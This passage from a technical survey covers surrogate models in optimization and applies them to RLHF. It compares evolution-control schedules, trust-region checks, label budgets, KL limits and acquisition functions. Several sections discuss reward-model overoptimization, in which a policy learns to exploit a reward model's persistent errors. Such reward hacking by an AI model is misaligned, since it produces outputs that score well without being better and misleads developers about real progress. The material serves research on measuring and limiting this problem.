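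An adaptive rule may add little if the engineer already checks often. *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (Repický, Bajer and colleagues, 2017) compared adaptive rules with fixed intervals of one and five generations on 24 test functions. The five-generation interval tended to do better early in the search and the one-generation interval later, perhaps because late candidates are so similar that small errors change their ranking. The best adaptive rule clearly beat the five-generation interval on problems with 10 or 20 variables, but was only slightly better than the one-generation interval.

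Pre-selection can also adapt, by changing how many offspring the surrogate screens for each one that gets a true evaluation. In *Evolution Strategies with Controlled Model Assistance* (Ulmer, Streichert and Zell, 2004), 35 offspring receive true scores in each generation, and the algorithm checks which of the true top five the surrogate also ranks in its top five. A perfect surrogate earns 160 points, and random choice averages about 23. The surrogate screens more offspring in the next generation if it does better than random choice, and fewer if it does worse. When the researchers added noise to the true scores partway through a run, the surrogate's selections got worse and the algorithm reduced the screening.

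### The best procedure at each level of accuracy

Real surrogates differ in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of accuracy. Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, therefore simulated a surrogate. To compare two designs, their program looks up both true scores and then reverses the correct answer with a set probability, such as 20% for an accuracy of 0.8. These lookups don't count towards the budget of true evaluations.

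They tested accuracies from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1.0. The six test functions came from a 2015 competition. Two had a single optimum, two had many, and two combined both kinds. Each function had a 10-variable and a 30-variable version. The population was 40, and each run could use 2,000 true evaluations. They ran every combination 21 times.

With 30 variables, the initial sample takes 150 evaluations and leaves 1,850. How many generations this buys depends on the procedure.

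| Procedure | True evaluations | Generations from 1,850 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | All 40 offspring | About 46 |
| Individual-based control | The best-predicted 20 in each generation | About 92 |
| Generation-based control | One design every 30 generations | 55,500 |
| Pre-selection | Offspring that the surrogate rates above their parents | Varies |

In pre-selection, the number of true evaluations depends on how many offspring pass the surrogate's filter. Suppose 5% of offspring are truly better than their parents. Without a surrogate, finding one improvement takes 20 true evaluations on average. With a surrogate whose accuracy is 0.5, half of the good offspring and half of the bad ones pass, so it still takes 20. With an accuracy of 0.9, 4.5% of all offspring are good ones that pass and 9.5% are bad ones that pass, so it takes about three. With a perfect surrogate, it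 takes one.

The results for pre-selection fit this arithmetic. The final score improved with every step in accuracy on all six functions, and at an accuracy of 0.5 it was about the same as without a surrogate. Individual-based control levelled off sooner, with few significant differences between accuracies of 0.7 and above. Generation-based control levelled off at about 0.8. When the surrogate was guessing, generation-based control ended up worse than no surrogate on five of the six 30-variable functions, because it relied on random predictions for tens of thousands of generations.

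A surrogate with an accuracy of 0.9 sometimes did better than a perfect one under individual-based and generation-based control, although most of the differences at high accuracies were not significant. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that errors let some worse designs survive, which keeps the population varied.

They then compared the procedures with each other and recommended one for each range of accuracy:

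| Surrogate accuracy | Recommended procedure |
|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.56 | Individual-based control |
| 0.57 to 0.99 | Generation-based control |
| 1.00 | Pre-selection |

These boundaries are approximate. Generation-based control matched or overtook individual-based control at accuracies between 0.51 and 0.57, depending on the function, and had done so on all six functions by 0.57. Even with a perfect surrogate, pre-selection was significantly better than generation-based control on only three of the six 30-variable functions. Since no learned surrogate is perfect, it makes sense in practice to rely on the surrogate for long stretches once it is right at least 57% of the time.

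### Why the 0.57 threshold doesn't carry over to reward models

This would be surprising advice for someone training a language model, because a reward model that agrees with people 57% of the time is barely better than a coin toss. The advice works in the experiment because the simulated surrogate draws a new error for every comparison. If design A is better than design B and the surrogate compares them 101 times with an accuracy of 0.57, the majority of its answers will favour A with a probability of about 92%. The search doesn't repeat comparisons in exactly this way, but a design that wins by luck has to keep winning in later generations, and eventually it loses.

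A reward model's errors don't average out like this. Until someone retrains it, it gives the same response the same score every time, and responses that resemble an overrated one are probably overrated too. The policy can therefore learn to produce more of them. Searches that evolve formulas for stock trading may face the same danger, because the true evaluation is a slow test on historical data and a surrogate stands in for it. According to *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026), a surrogate that systematically misjudges new kinds of formula may steer the search towards a false optimum, so that the slow tests are wasted on false positives.

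Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the surrogate's accuracy constant over time and across the search space, while a real surrogate is more accurate in some regions than in others. An overall accuracy of 0.8 could mean 0.9 near the training data and 0.5 in the regions the policy is moving towards. Their simulated surrogate also never learns from true evaluations. With a real surrogate, much of the value of a true evaluation comes from correcting the surrogate's errors, so leaving this out favours procedures that rarely consult the true objective.

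Experiments with real neural networks suggest that much more checking is needed. Generation-based control in the Hanawa study gave a true evaluation to one offspring in 1,200. Jin and Sendhoff needed true evaluations for about half of the offspring to get close to the optimum, even with retraining. For generation-based control, they advised using the true objective in more than half of all generations when the surrogate might have a false optimum. Pre-selection, which Hanawa and colleagues recommend only for a perfect surrogate, was the most stable method in Gräning and colleagues' experiments with real networks. The studies used different algorithms and test functions, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of lasting errors, but it is in the expected direction.

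Generation-based control did badly when the surrogate was guessing because it relied on wrong predictions many times in a row. If the surrogate's errors persisted, the same harm would probably begin at a much higher accuracy. How much higher can't be determined from the experiments, and there may be no single threshold, because a reward model's overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether optimization can find its errors.

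### A proof that favours long intervals

In *Linear Evaluation Complexity of Surrogate-Assisted (1 + 1)-EA on OneMax*, Kramer (2026) calculates how many true evaluations a surrogate saves in one simple case. OneMax is the task of turning a random string of n zeros and ones into all ones, scored by the number of ones. At every step the algorithm flips each bit with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if its score is at least as high.

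Let pᵢ be the chance that a step improves a string with i ones, and ρᵢ the chance that the algorithm consults the true objective at that step. The string keeps i ones for an average of 1/pᵢ steps, and a share ρᵢ of those steps costs a true evaluation. The expected total is therefore

E[T] = Σ ρᵢ / pᵢ.

Without a surrogate, every ρᵢ is 1 and the sum is about e × n × ln n. Kramer adds a surrogate that judges a comparison correctly with probability γ and consults the true objective once every k steps. This lowers ρᵢ to 1/k and pᵢ to γpᵢ, so the number of true evaluations falls by a factor of γk. If k grows in proportion to log n, the logarithm cancels and the number of true evaluations grows only linearly with n.

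Simulations with γ = 0.9 came fairly close to the formula. For n = 1,600 and k = 7, the surrogate cut the average number of true evaluations from 28,831 to 4,971, a factor of 5.8, compared with the predicted 6.3. For n = 50 and k = 4, the factor was 3.4. The paper describes the saving as more than tenfold, which its own figures contradict. The algorithm as written also compares true scores in some correction steps that aren't included in the formula.

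The formula can't be used to choose the interval, because it always predicts fewer true evaluations for a longer one. For n = 1,600, it predicts that consulting the true objective once every 1,000 steps would reduce the total to about 32 evaluations. The proof assumes that the surrogate stays equally accurate however long it goes without correction, and that its errors slow the search but never move it backwards. In reward-model training, both assumptions fail when the policy moves away from the labelled data and its true score starts to fall, which is also what makes long intervals dangerous.

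### Changing the rule during a search

An engineer can combine several evolution controls instead of choosing one for the whole search. In *Evolution Control Ensemble Models for Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithms*, Briffoteaux, Ragonnet and colleagues combined controls in searches that generated 64 candidates per cycle, simulated the eight most promising, used predictions for the next 24, and discarded the rest. Some controls ranked the candidates with the best predictions as most promising, some ranked those farthest from any design already simulated, and others balanced the two.

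They combined these controls in three ways. The first switched from one control to another when the search had used a preset share of its budget. The second gave a control credit when it favoured candidates whose scores the surrogate had predicted well, and used the control with the most credit in the next cycle. The third took a vote among the controls.

The researchers tested 31 single and combined controls on three functions of six variables, with three types of surrogate and 50 runs each. Preset switching had the best average in five of the nine pairings of function and surrogate. In four of those five, the best rule was the same: it simulated distant candidates until it had used 75% of the budget, then switched to those with the best predictions. The differences between the leading rules were often small compared with the variation between runs. Where the surrogate was very accurate,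 choosing the candidates with the best predictions throughout had the best average. The credit and voting methods generally did worse than preset switching, so someone still has to choose the switching points in advance.

They also applied nine controls to a simulation of COVID-19 in Spain. The task was to decide how much to reduce social contact in each of 16 age groups, so as to reach herd immunity with the fewest deaths. Each search had 30 minutes on 18 processor cores. Without a surrogate, the best plans averaged 15,025 deaths. Only one control improved on this, with 13,936. It began with distant candidates, moved to a mixture, and finished with the candidates that had the best predictions. The control that always chose the best predictions came last, with 23,265 deaths. Using a surrogate can therefore make a search worse if the engineer checks only the candidates with the best predictions.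 However, the search without a surrogate was unusually hard to beat here, because each true evaluation was a simulation that took only 12 seconds.

### Schedules for human labels

None of these experiments used a reward model or a human judge, but each procedure has a rough counterpart in human labelling.

| Evolution control | Labelling schedule |
|---|---|
| No control | Offline: people label once, before training |
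| Generation-based | Periodic: people label between long stretches of training |
| Individual-based | Continuous: people label some of the responses throughout training |
| Pre-selection | People must approve a change before it takes effect |

Offline labelling is the closest match. If people test the finished policy, this corresponds to simulating the winning design at the end.

Periodic labelling resembles generation-based control, with a labelling round in place of each control cycle, but checking a policy takes far more than one judgement. A developer needs roughly 400 comparisons to estimate, within about five percentage points, how often people prefer a new policy's responses to the old one's. At that rate, the 2,000 true evaluations in the Hanawa study would take 800,000 comparisons. A developer can afford only a few such checks, and the comparisons must also provide enough data to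 correct the reward model.

Amodei and colleagues proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes, which amounts to individual-based control with the random strategy. In individual-based control, the true score replaces the prediction before the algorithm decides which designs survive. With continuous human labelling, as in RLHF, the label normally goes into the reward model's training data instead. People are also slow, so the reward model's mistaken score may already have changed the policy by the time a label arrives.

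Pre-selecting single responses would require a person to approve each one before training reinforces it, which would give up most of the savings from using a reward model. Pre-selection makes more sense for whole policies. A developer could train several versions against the reward model, have people compare the most promising ones with the current policy, and replace it only if people prefer a new one. If a new policy exploited the reward model, the developer could waste a training run and some labels, but would keep the current policy as long as people noticed that the new one was worse.

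Adaptive control needs a measure of the reward model's error, and Err, the measure that Loshchilov and colleagues use, is easy to adapt. It becomes the share of new human comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. The comparisons have to use the current policy's responses, because accuracy on an old test set is little guide to accuracy on those responses. The 20-generation maximum has no natural equivalent, so the developer would have to choose the longest stretch of training to allow between rounds of human comparisons.

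Human disagreement also distorts the measure. Suppose that on a typical pair 75% of people prefer one response and 25% the other. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice would still have an Err of 0.25 against individual labels. The formula would then allow eight generations instead of 20, and more labels could never raise that number. To correct for this, the developer needs several people to judge some of the same pairs, to estimate how much of the error comes from their disagreement.

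## How far to optimize before asking for new labels

Adaptive evolution control counts generations, but a reward model's errors depend on how far the policy has moved from the labelled responses, and that distance can vary for the same number of training steps. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against one of their small reward models. The larger policy moved less per step, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If new labels had arrived after a fixed number of steps, they would have come too late for the small policy or too early for the large one. The researchers tried only two policy sizes, but the result suggests requesting new labels based on how far the policy has moved rather than how long it has trained.

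### Trust regions

Engineers already have a method that works this way. In 1998, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapted it from classical optimization, where the surrogate is always a simple quadratic formula, to engineering surrogates of any kind. The *trust region* is the area around the current design in which the engineer trusts the surrogate, and its size is the *radius*. The method repeats five steps:

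1. Fit the surrogate so that its value and slope match the true objective at the current design.
2. Find the design that the surrogate rates best within the radius.
3. Simulate that design, and divide the actual improvement by the improvement the surrogate predicted.
4. Move to the new design if it is really better. Otherwise, stay at the current one.
5. Shrink the radius if the ratio is below 0.10, widen it if the ratio is above 0.75, and keep it otherwise.

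The two thresholds are typical values, not fixed parts of the method. A ratio above 1 means the surrogate underestimated the improvement. The radius also grows in this case, because the surrogate only has to lead the search to better designs.

We can try this on the earlier toy example, where the true score is −x² and a straight-line surrogate made the search alternate between −1 and 4. Suppose the radius starts at 5 and the engineer divides it by four whenever the ratio is below 0.10.

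| Current x | Radius | Proposed x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | −15 | −1.5 | Stay, shrink radius |
| −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.38 | Move, keep radius |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | −1 | 0.63 | −0.94 | −1.5 | Stay, shrink radius |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.38 | Move, keep radius |

After four simulations, the search is within 0.07 of the best setting. Two of the simulations tested designs that the search rejected, but it never moved to a worse design.

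Alexandrov and colleagues outline a proof that the method converges from any starting design, under four conditions. The true objective must be smooth, with a limit to how good it can get. The surrogate must match its value and slope at every current design. The surrogate's curvature must stay bounded. Each step must achieve at least a fixed fraction of the predicted improvement from simply following the slope. The ratio test works because the slopes match, as any surrogate with the right value and slope becomes accurate if the radius is small enough. The proof guarantees only that the slope of the true objective approaches zero, so the search may end at a local optimum.

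### Comparing the new policy with the old one

For a language model, the policy at the last labelling round can take the place of the current design, and √KL from that policy can measure the radius. The developer optimizes until the policy reaches the radius, then samples one response from the old policy and one from the new policy for each of several hundred random prompts. For each pair, the reward model predicts the probability that a person will prefer the new policy's response. The average of these probabilities is the predicted win rate. People then compare the same pairs without knowing which policy wrote which response. Since 50% means no improvement, the ratio is

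(actual win rate − 50%) / (predicted win rate − 50%).

Suppose the reward model predicts a win rate of 70%, and people prefer the new response in 232 of 400 pairs, or 58%. The ratio is 8/20 = 0.40. Given sampling error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.64, but that whole range lies between the two thresholds, so the developer adopts the new policy and keeps the radius. If people preferred the new response in only 204 pairs, the ratio would be 0.05 and the developer would shrink the radius. Under the rule in step 4, the developer would still adopt the new policy because 51% is more than half, although 204 out of 400 is no real evidence of improvement. Alexandrov and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which the developer adopts the new policy only if the ratio exceeds a small positive threshold. This seems safer when human comparisons are noisy.

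After calculating the ratio, the developer can use the same comparisons to help train the next reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to do so. Its bound on the reward model's error depends partly on how well the labelled data cover the current policy's responses, so labels collected closer to that policy can tighten the bound. The analysis doesn't give a rule for how many labels to collect.

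The convergence guarantee doesn't carry over with the test. Matching the value is easy, because only differences in reward matter and the developer can set the old policy's average to zero. Matching the slope would require the reward model to predict correctly how much people would like or dislike every small change to the policy. If it rewards length but people don't care about length, part of every predicted gain is false at any radius. When the ratio stays low as the radius shrinks, the developer needs a better reward model.

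A ratio that falls as the policy moves further is a better sign of overoptimization than any single value. In the earlier example of normally distributed errors, the ratio would be 0.5 at every distance if measured in scores rather than win rates, yet further optimization would still help.

Small steps also take more human comparisons to check. If the reward model predicts a win rate of 75%, the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.75 correspond to actual win rates of 52.5% and 68.8%, and about 150 comparisons can tell these apart. If it predicts 55%, they correspond to 50.5% and 53.8%, and the developer needs about 3,800 comparisons. Halving the predicted gain roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. An engineer with an exact simulation can shrink the radius until the surrogate works, but a developer who relies on human judges will run out of labels first. The test is an analogy from engineering,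 and none of the language-model experiments described below used it.

### What a given number of comparisons can support

The ratio test finds a suitable distance by trial. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias try to derive it from the amount of labelled data. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy K nats from a starting policy that has no information about the rewards. The average true reward can then rise by at most

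σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit on the gain using K and another using M, and the lower one applies. For the limit from K, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Intuitively, a policy can raise its average reward only by shifting probability towards responses that the starting policy rarely produces, and in a normal distribution, responses become rare very quickly as their reward rises.

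The limit from M follows from counting the responses that people have compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so no policy can do better on average than picking the best relevant response that people have compared. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Adding 1 inside the logarithm allows for falling back on a response that nobody has compared. The bound holds for noisy labels and for any way of using them. The paper also constructs a policy that comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large.

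If 1% of responses are relevant to a typical prompt, so that p = 0.01, the limits from M are as follows:

| Comparisons | KL at which the data become the limit | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 nats | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the bound by only about 20%, and the developer must also let the policy move another 2.3 nats to benefit from it. The next tenfold increase adds 14%.

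The formula can't set a KL budget by itself, because p stands in for how well comparisons generalize from one prompt to another, and nobody knows its value. If p were 0.001, 10,000 comparisons would support 3.0 nats instead of 5.3. The bound also doesn't show when the true reward starts to fall. In the theory, the surrogate is the best possible estimate from the data, so optimizing beyond the limit is useless but harmless. With real reward models, it can lower the true reward.

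Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. It labelled 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 real chat prompts, and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of those labels. For each reward model, the researchers tried best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these peaks. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, the fits were:

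| f(M) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The square root of the logarithm also fitted well with larger reward models and with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. It fitted well too with a second method that reweights the starting policy's responses by an exponential of their scores. Its R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across ten settings.

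These results are strong evidence that returns to labelling diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. With the smallest reward model, the tests couldn't distinguish √(log M) from log M, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the run with 600 comparisons covered only two prompts. The curve therefore combines the benefits of more comparisons and more varied prompts. Both optimization methods only chose among or reweighted the starting policy's responses, and the researchers didn't train any policy with reinforcement learning.

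The theorem assumes the developer chooses pairs without information about their rewards. Later labelling rounds violate this assumption because the policy that produces the new responses has already learned from earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive labelling to future work. In their model, choosing pairs adaptively probably wouldn't raise the limit. Rewards are independent, so earlier labels give no information about a response that nobody has compared, and M comparisons still cover at most 2M draws from the same distribution. In practice, though, the policy improves between rounds, so its new responses come from a better distribution, which the model doesn't include.

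Applying the bound separately to each round doesn't solve this. Ten rounds of 10,000 comparisons would then allow a gain of about 33σ, compared with 3.9σ for one round of 100,000. A gain that large is hard to believe because the policy's responses become more alike as it improves, leaving less variation to select from.

### Why the same KL can mean different amounts of optimization

Even a well-chosen KL budget applies to only one optimization method. In best-of-n sampling, divergence grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and many of the changes may have nothing to do with reward. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

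Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its responses with the word "Certainly", and training raises this to 100% and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 100 = 4.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-270 sampling, but the responses are no better. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a lot with little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

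For the same reason, a developer can't use the 5.3 nats in the table above to decide when to stop a reinforcement-learning run. KL is more useful within one method, where a developer could find the KL distance at which the ratio of actual to predicted improvement drops, then use that distance for similar runs. The predicted win rate over the old policy might be an even better trigger, because reward-model scores are easier to compare across methods than KL. The predicted win rate also determines how many comparisons the check will need.

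### Splitting the distance into rounds

If a policy is to travel a total distance d, measured in √KL, the developer can collect new labels several times along the way. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the benefit. With k equal rounds, each covers a distance of d/k and gains

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total over k rounds is

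d(α − β log d + β log k).

Without new labels, the gain would be d(α − β log d), so the extra rounds add β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derive the same result in their discussion of iterated training. They point out that new rounds don't recover losses already included in α, such as the loss from selecting on ordinary noise. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen.

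The total gain under the formula is also larger when rounds cover equal distances. For example, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, two rounds of distance 2 gain 2.61 in total, while rounds of 3 and 1 gain 2.35. Rounds of equal duration may cover unequal distances, which is another reason to trigger new labels by distance.

Taken literally, the result favours an endless number of rounds. Gao and colleagues warn that it can hold only up to some number, because they expect the formula to break down at very short distances. They also tried a version with log(1 + d) in place of log d, which avoids the infinite slope at the start but predicted results at larger distances substantially worse. With the same illustrative values, the two versions give very different answers for many short rounds:

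| Rounds | Total gain, log d | Total gain, log(1 + d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 5.39 | 3.19 |
| 100 | 10.44 | 3.92 |

In the second version, the total cannot exceed αd, which is 4 here. Both versions predict a large benefit from the first few rounds, but only the first version predicts a large benefit from the hundredth round.

The assumption that α and β stay constant is doubtful. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, which suggests that α may fall as a policy improves. But each round also adds labels to the reward model's training data, which could reduce β. In the only direct test among these sources, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that improvement slowed after three rounds for most of the methods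 they tried.

Distances also add up only if the policy keeps moving in the same direction. Gao and colleagues based this assumption on single training runs, in which √KL grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. New labels are collected to correct the reward model, so they may change the direction. In the simplest geometric picture, four moves of length 1 at right angles to each other end only 2 units from the start. A developer who measures distance only from the original policy would then underestimate how far the policy has travelled since its first labels.

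### Going further on old labels

A developer who can't afford another round might try to get more from the labels already collected. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the same comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the current one, a comparison between responses A and B to prompt x gets the weight

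w = (π(A|x) × π(B|x)) / (π₀(A|x) × π₀(B|x)).

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to produce response A, and twice as likely to produce response B, the pair counts six times when the reward model is retrained. This is *importance weighting*, a standard correction for training data that come from a different distribution than the one the model will be used on. After each stage of reinforcement learning, the researchers calculate new weights, retrain the reward model and continue from the current policy. They also reset the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one.

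The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and determined how often each policy's responses beat the dataset's reference responses.

| Policy and task | Standard reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
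| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chatbot answers. Only the first row is an average of several runs. In a longer run with the smallest policy, the win rate reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five, so the benefit seemed to level off. Three stages took 653 minutes of computing, compared with 549 for standard training, and needed no new labels.

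However, the weights probably did not cause much of the improvement. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weights can become enormous. If every token in two 50-token responses becomes 10% more likely, the pair's weight is almost 14,000. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a few such pairs could make the correction useless.

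To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues cap the weights at 10 and then raise them to the power of 0.001. By their formula, no weight can exceed about 1.002, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still gets a weight of 0.986. The retrained reward model therefore learns from almost the same data as the original.

The paper's own comparison supports the same conclusion. In a single run with the smallest policy, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Resetting the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. The 1.1-point difference between the last two results is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

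In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied these resets without reweighting. Resets raised the summary win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of four policies and left the fourth about the same. On a chatbot task, they did no better overall than an ordinary KL penalty.

No weaker penalty that the researchers tried matched the resets, although in theory one should. If π₀ is the starting policy, c the strength of the penalty and r the reward model's score, a fully optimized policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/c). Optimizing again from that policy multiplies it by exp(r/c) again, which gives π₀ × exp(2r/c), the same result as a single run with half the penalty.

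Their explanation is that long training within each stage leads the policy to regions where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward, and that the reward model tends to be more accurate there. In one run they tracked, the reward model's error on the policy's current responses did fall late in each stage. Penalizing the reward's sensitivity to parameter changes directly, without a KL penalty, beat the ordinary KL penalty for all three policy sizes on the chatbot task. The largest policy, with 3 billion parameters, had a win rate of 59.2% with the sensitivity penalty and 52.8% with the KL penalty. The researchers warn that penalizing sensitivity could also steer a policy towards a region where the reward model's scores are stable but wrong.

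Neither method can supply comparisons between kinds of response that the starting policy never wrote. Reweighting only changes the emphasis on comparisons already in the dataset. If the policy learns a new way to exploit the reward model during training, the dataset may contain nothing to correct it. A developer who uses these methods to optimize further on old labels still needs new human comparisons to check whether the predicted improvement is real.

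## Which candidates to evaluate: infill criteria

To choose what to simulate or label next, the engineer computes an infill criterion, or *acquisition function*, from the surrogate's predictions and evaluates the candidate with the highest value. *Bayesian optimization* is a search that combines such a criterion with a probabilistic surrogate, usually a Gaussian process. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that maximizing the criterion takes almost no resources compared with running a real experiment.

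Suppose higher scores are better, the best design simulated so far scores 10, and the surrogate makes these predictions for three untested designs:

| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 5 | 3 |

A is probably a slight improvement, B could turn out much better or much worse, and D is probably bad, but the surrogate's prediction for it is very uncertain.

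### The main criteria

In the formulas below, μ is a candidate's predicted mean, σ its standard deviation, and f* the best score so far.

*Predicted value* ranks candidates by μ and ignores σ, so it picks A. If the surrogate were exact, this would find the best design immediately.

*Probability of improvement* is the chance that a candidate beats f*. With s = (μ − f*)/σ, it equals Φ(s), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s. The chances are 84% for A, 37% for B and 5% for D, so this criterion also picks A. It does not depend on the size of the improvement. A candidate with A's mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 would have a 98% chance and rank above A, although its possible gains are smaller.

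*Expected improvement* does count the size. The improvement is f − f* if the candidate's true score f is higher than f*, and zero otherwise. Its average is

EI = σ(sΦ(s) + φ(s)),

where φ is the standard normal density. This gives 0.22 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.06 for D. B has less than half A's chance of beating 10, but when it does, it beats it by 1.03 on average, compared with 0.26 for A.

The *upper confidence bound*, μ + kσ, is an optimistic estimate of the candidate's score. The engineer chooses the weight k. With k = 2, the bounds are 10.6, 12.5 and 11.0, so B has the highest bound. A has the highest if k is below 0.54, and D does if k is above 3.

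*Thompson sampling* draws one random function from the surrogate's distribution and picks the candidate that scores best under it. Each candidate's chance of being picked is therefore the surrogate's probability that it is the best of the three. If the scores are independent, that chance is about 65% for A, 31% for B and 4% for D.

The *knowledge gradient* measures how much an evaluation would improve the engineer's final choice:

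KG = E[highest predicted mean after the evaluation] − highest predicted mean now.

Suppose the simulation is exact and its result doesn't change the predictions for the other candidates. Without another simulation, the engineer would choose A and expect 10.2. Simulating A changes that choice only if A turns out worse than 10, so it is worth 0.02. Simulating D is worth 0.05 and simulating B is worth 0.31.

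*Information gain* measures how much an evaluation would reduce uncertainty. If evaluation noise has standard deviation τ, the gain about a candidate's score is ½ log(1 + σ²/τ²). With τ = 1, this is 0.02 nats for A, 0.59 for B and 1.15 for D. It always ranks candidates by σ, so it picks D. *Entropy search* methods instead measure information about where the best design is or how good it is, which makes a candidate like D less attractive.

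| Criterion | A | B | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 10.2 | 9.5 | 5 | A |
| Probability of improvement | 84% | 37% | 5% | A |
| Expected improvement | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.06 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, k = 2 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 | B |
| Thompson sampling, chance of selection | 65% | 31% | 4% | Usually A |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.05 | B |
| Information gain, τ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 1.15 | D |

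Predicted value and probability of improvement are criteria for finding a good design now. Information gain is a criterion for improving the model, whether or not this helps find a good design. The knowledge gradient also rewards improving the model, but only as far as this leads to a better final choice. Expected improvement is a criterion for finding a good design now, but it favours uncertain candidates because they could exceed their predicted value by more. The upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling also combine the two aims.

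*Greed is Good* (De Ath, Everson and colleagues, 2019) shows that maximizing expected improvement or the upper confidence bound never selects a candidate if another has both a higher mean and a higher standard deviation. Expected improvement rises with the mean at the rate Φ(s) and with the standard deviation at the rate φ(s), both of which are always positive. Probability of improvement lacks this property because extra uncertainty lowers it whenever the predicted mean is above f*.

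### How each criterion can fail

Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, tried several of these criteria on a deceptive function of one variable. The first few samples make the function look almost like a parabola, but the function's best point lies in a gap between two of those samples.

A search that always picks the point with the best predicted value can stall. If the engineer has already simulated that point, simulating it again adds nothing, and the search stops at a point that may not even be a local optimum. The confidence bound also failed, even though Jones used a cautious five standard deviations. The early samples made the surrogate underestimate its uncertainty, so its bound for the gap never reached the best score found, and the search never returned there.

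Probability of improvement can use any target T in place of f*, and Jones's results depended heavily on the target chosen. With a target 25% better than the current best, the search found the right region within 11 iterations, but with a target only 1% better, it was still searching around its first good point.

Expected improvement found the best point only after searching almost exhaustively around the first good one. Because the surrogate was too confident elsewhere, only nearby points seemed to offer any improvement.

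Jones also shows that trying every target T produces the same set of choices as trying every weight k. In the example with three candidates, probability of improvement picks A for targets below 10.31, B for targets between 10.31 and 14, and D above that. The confidence bound makes the same switches at k = 0.54 and k = 3. Keeping one target throughout a search still differs from keeping one weight, because the weight that matches a given target changes as new data arrive.

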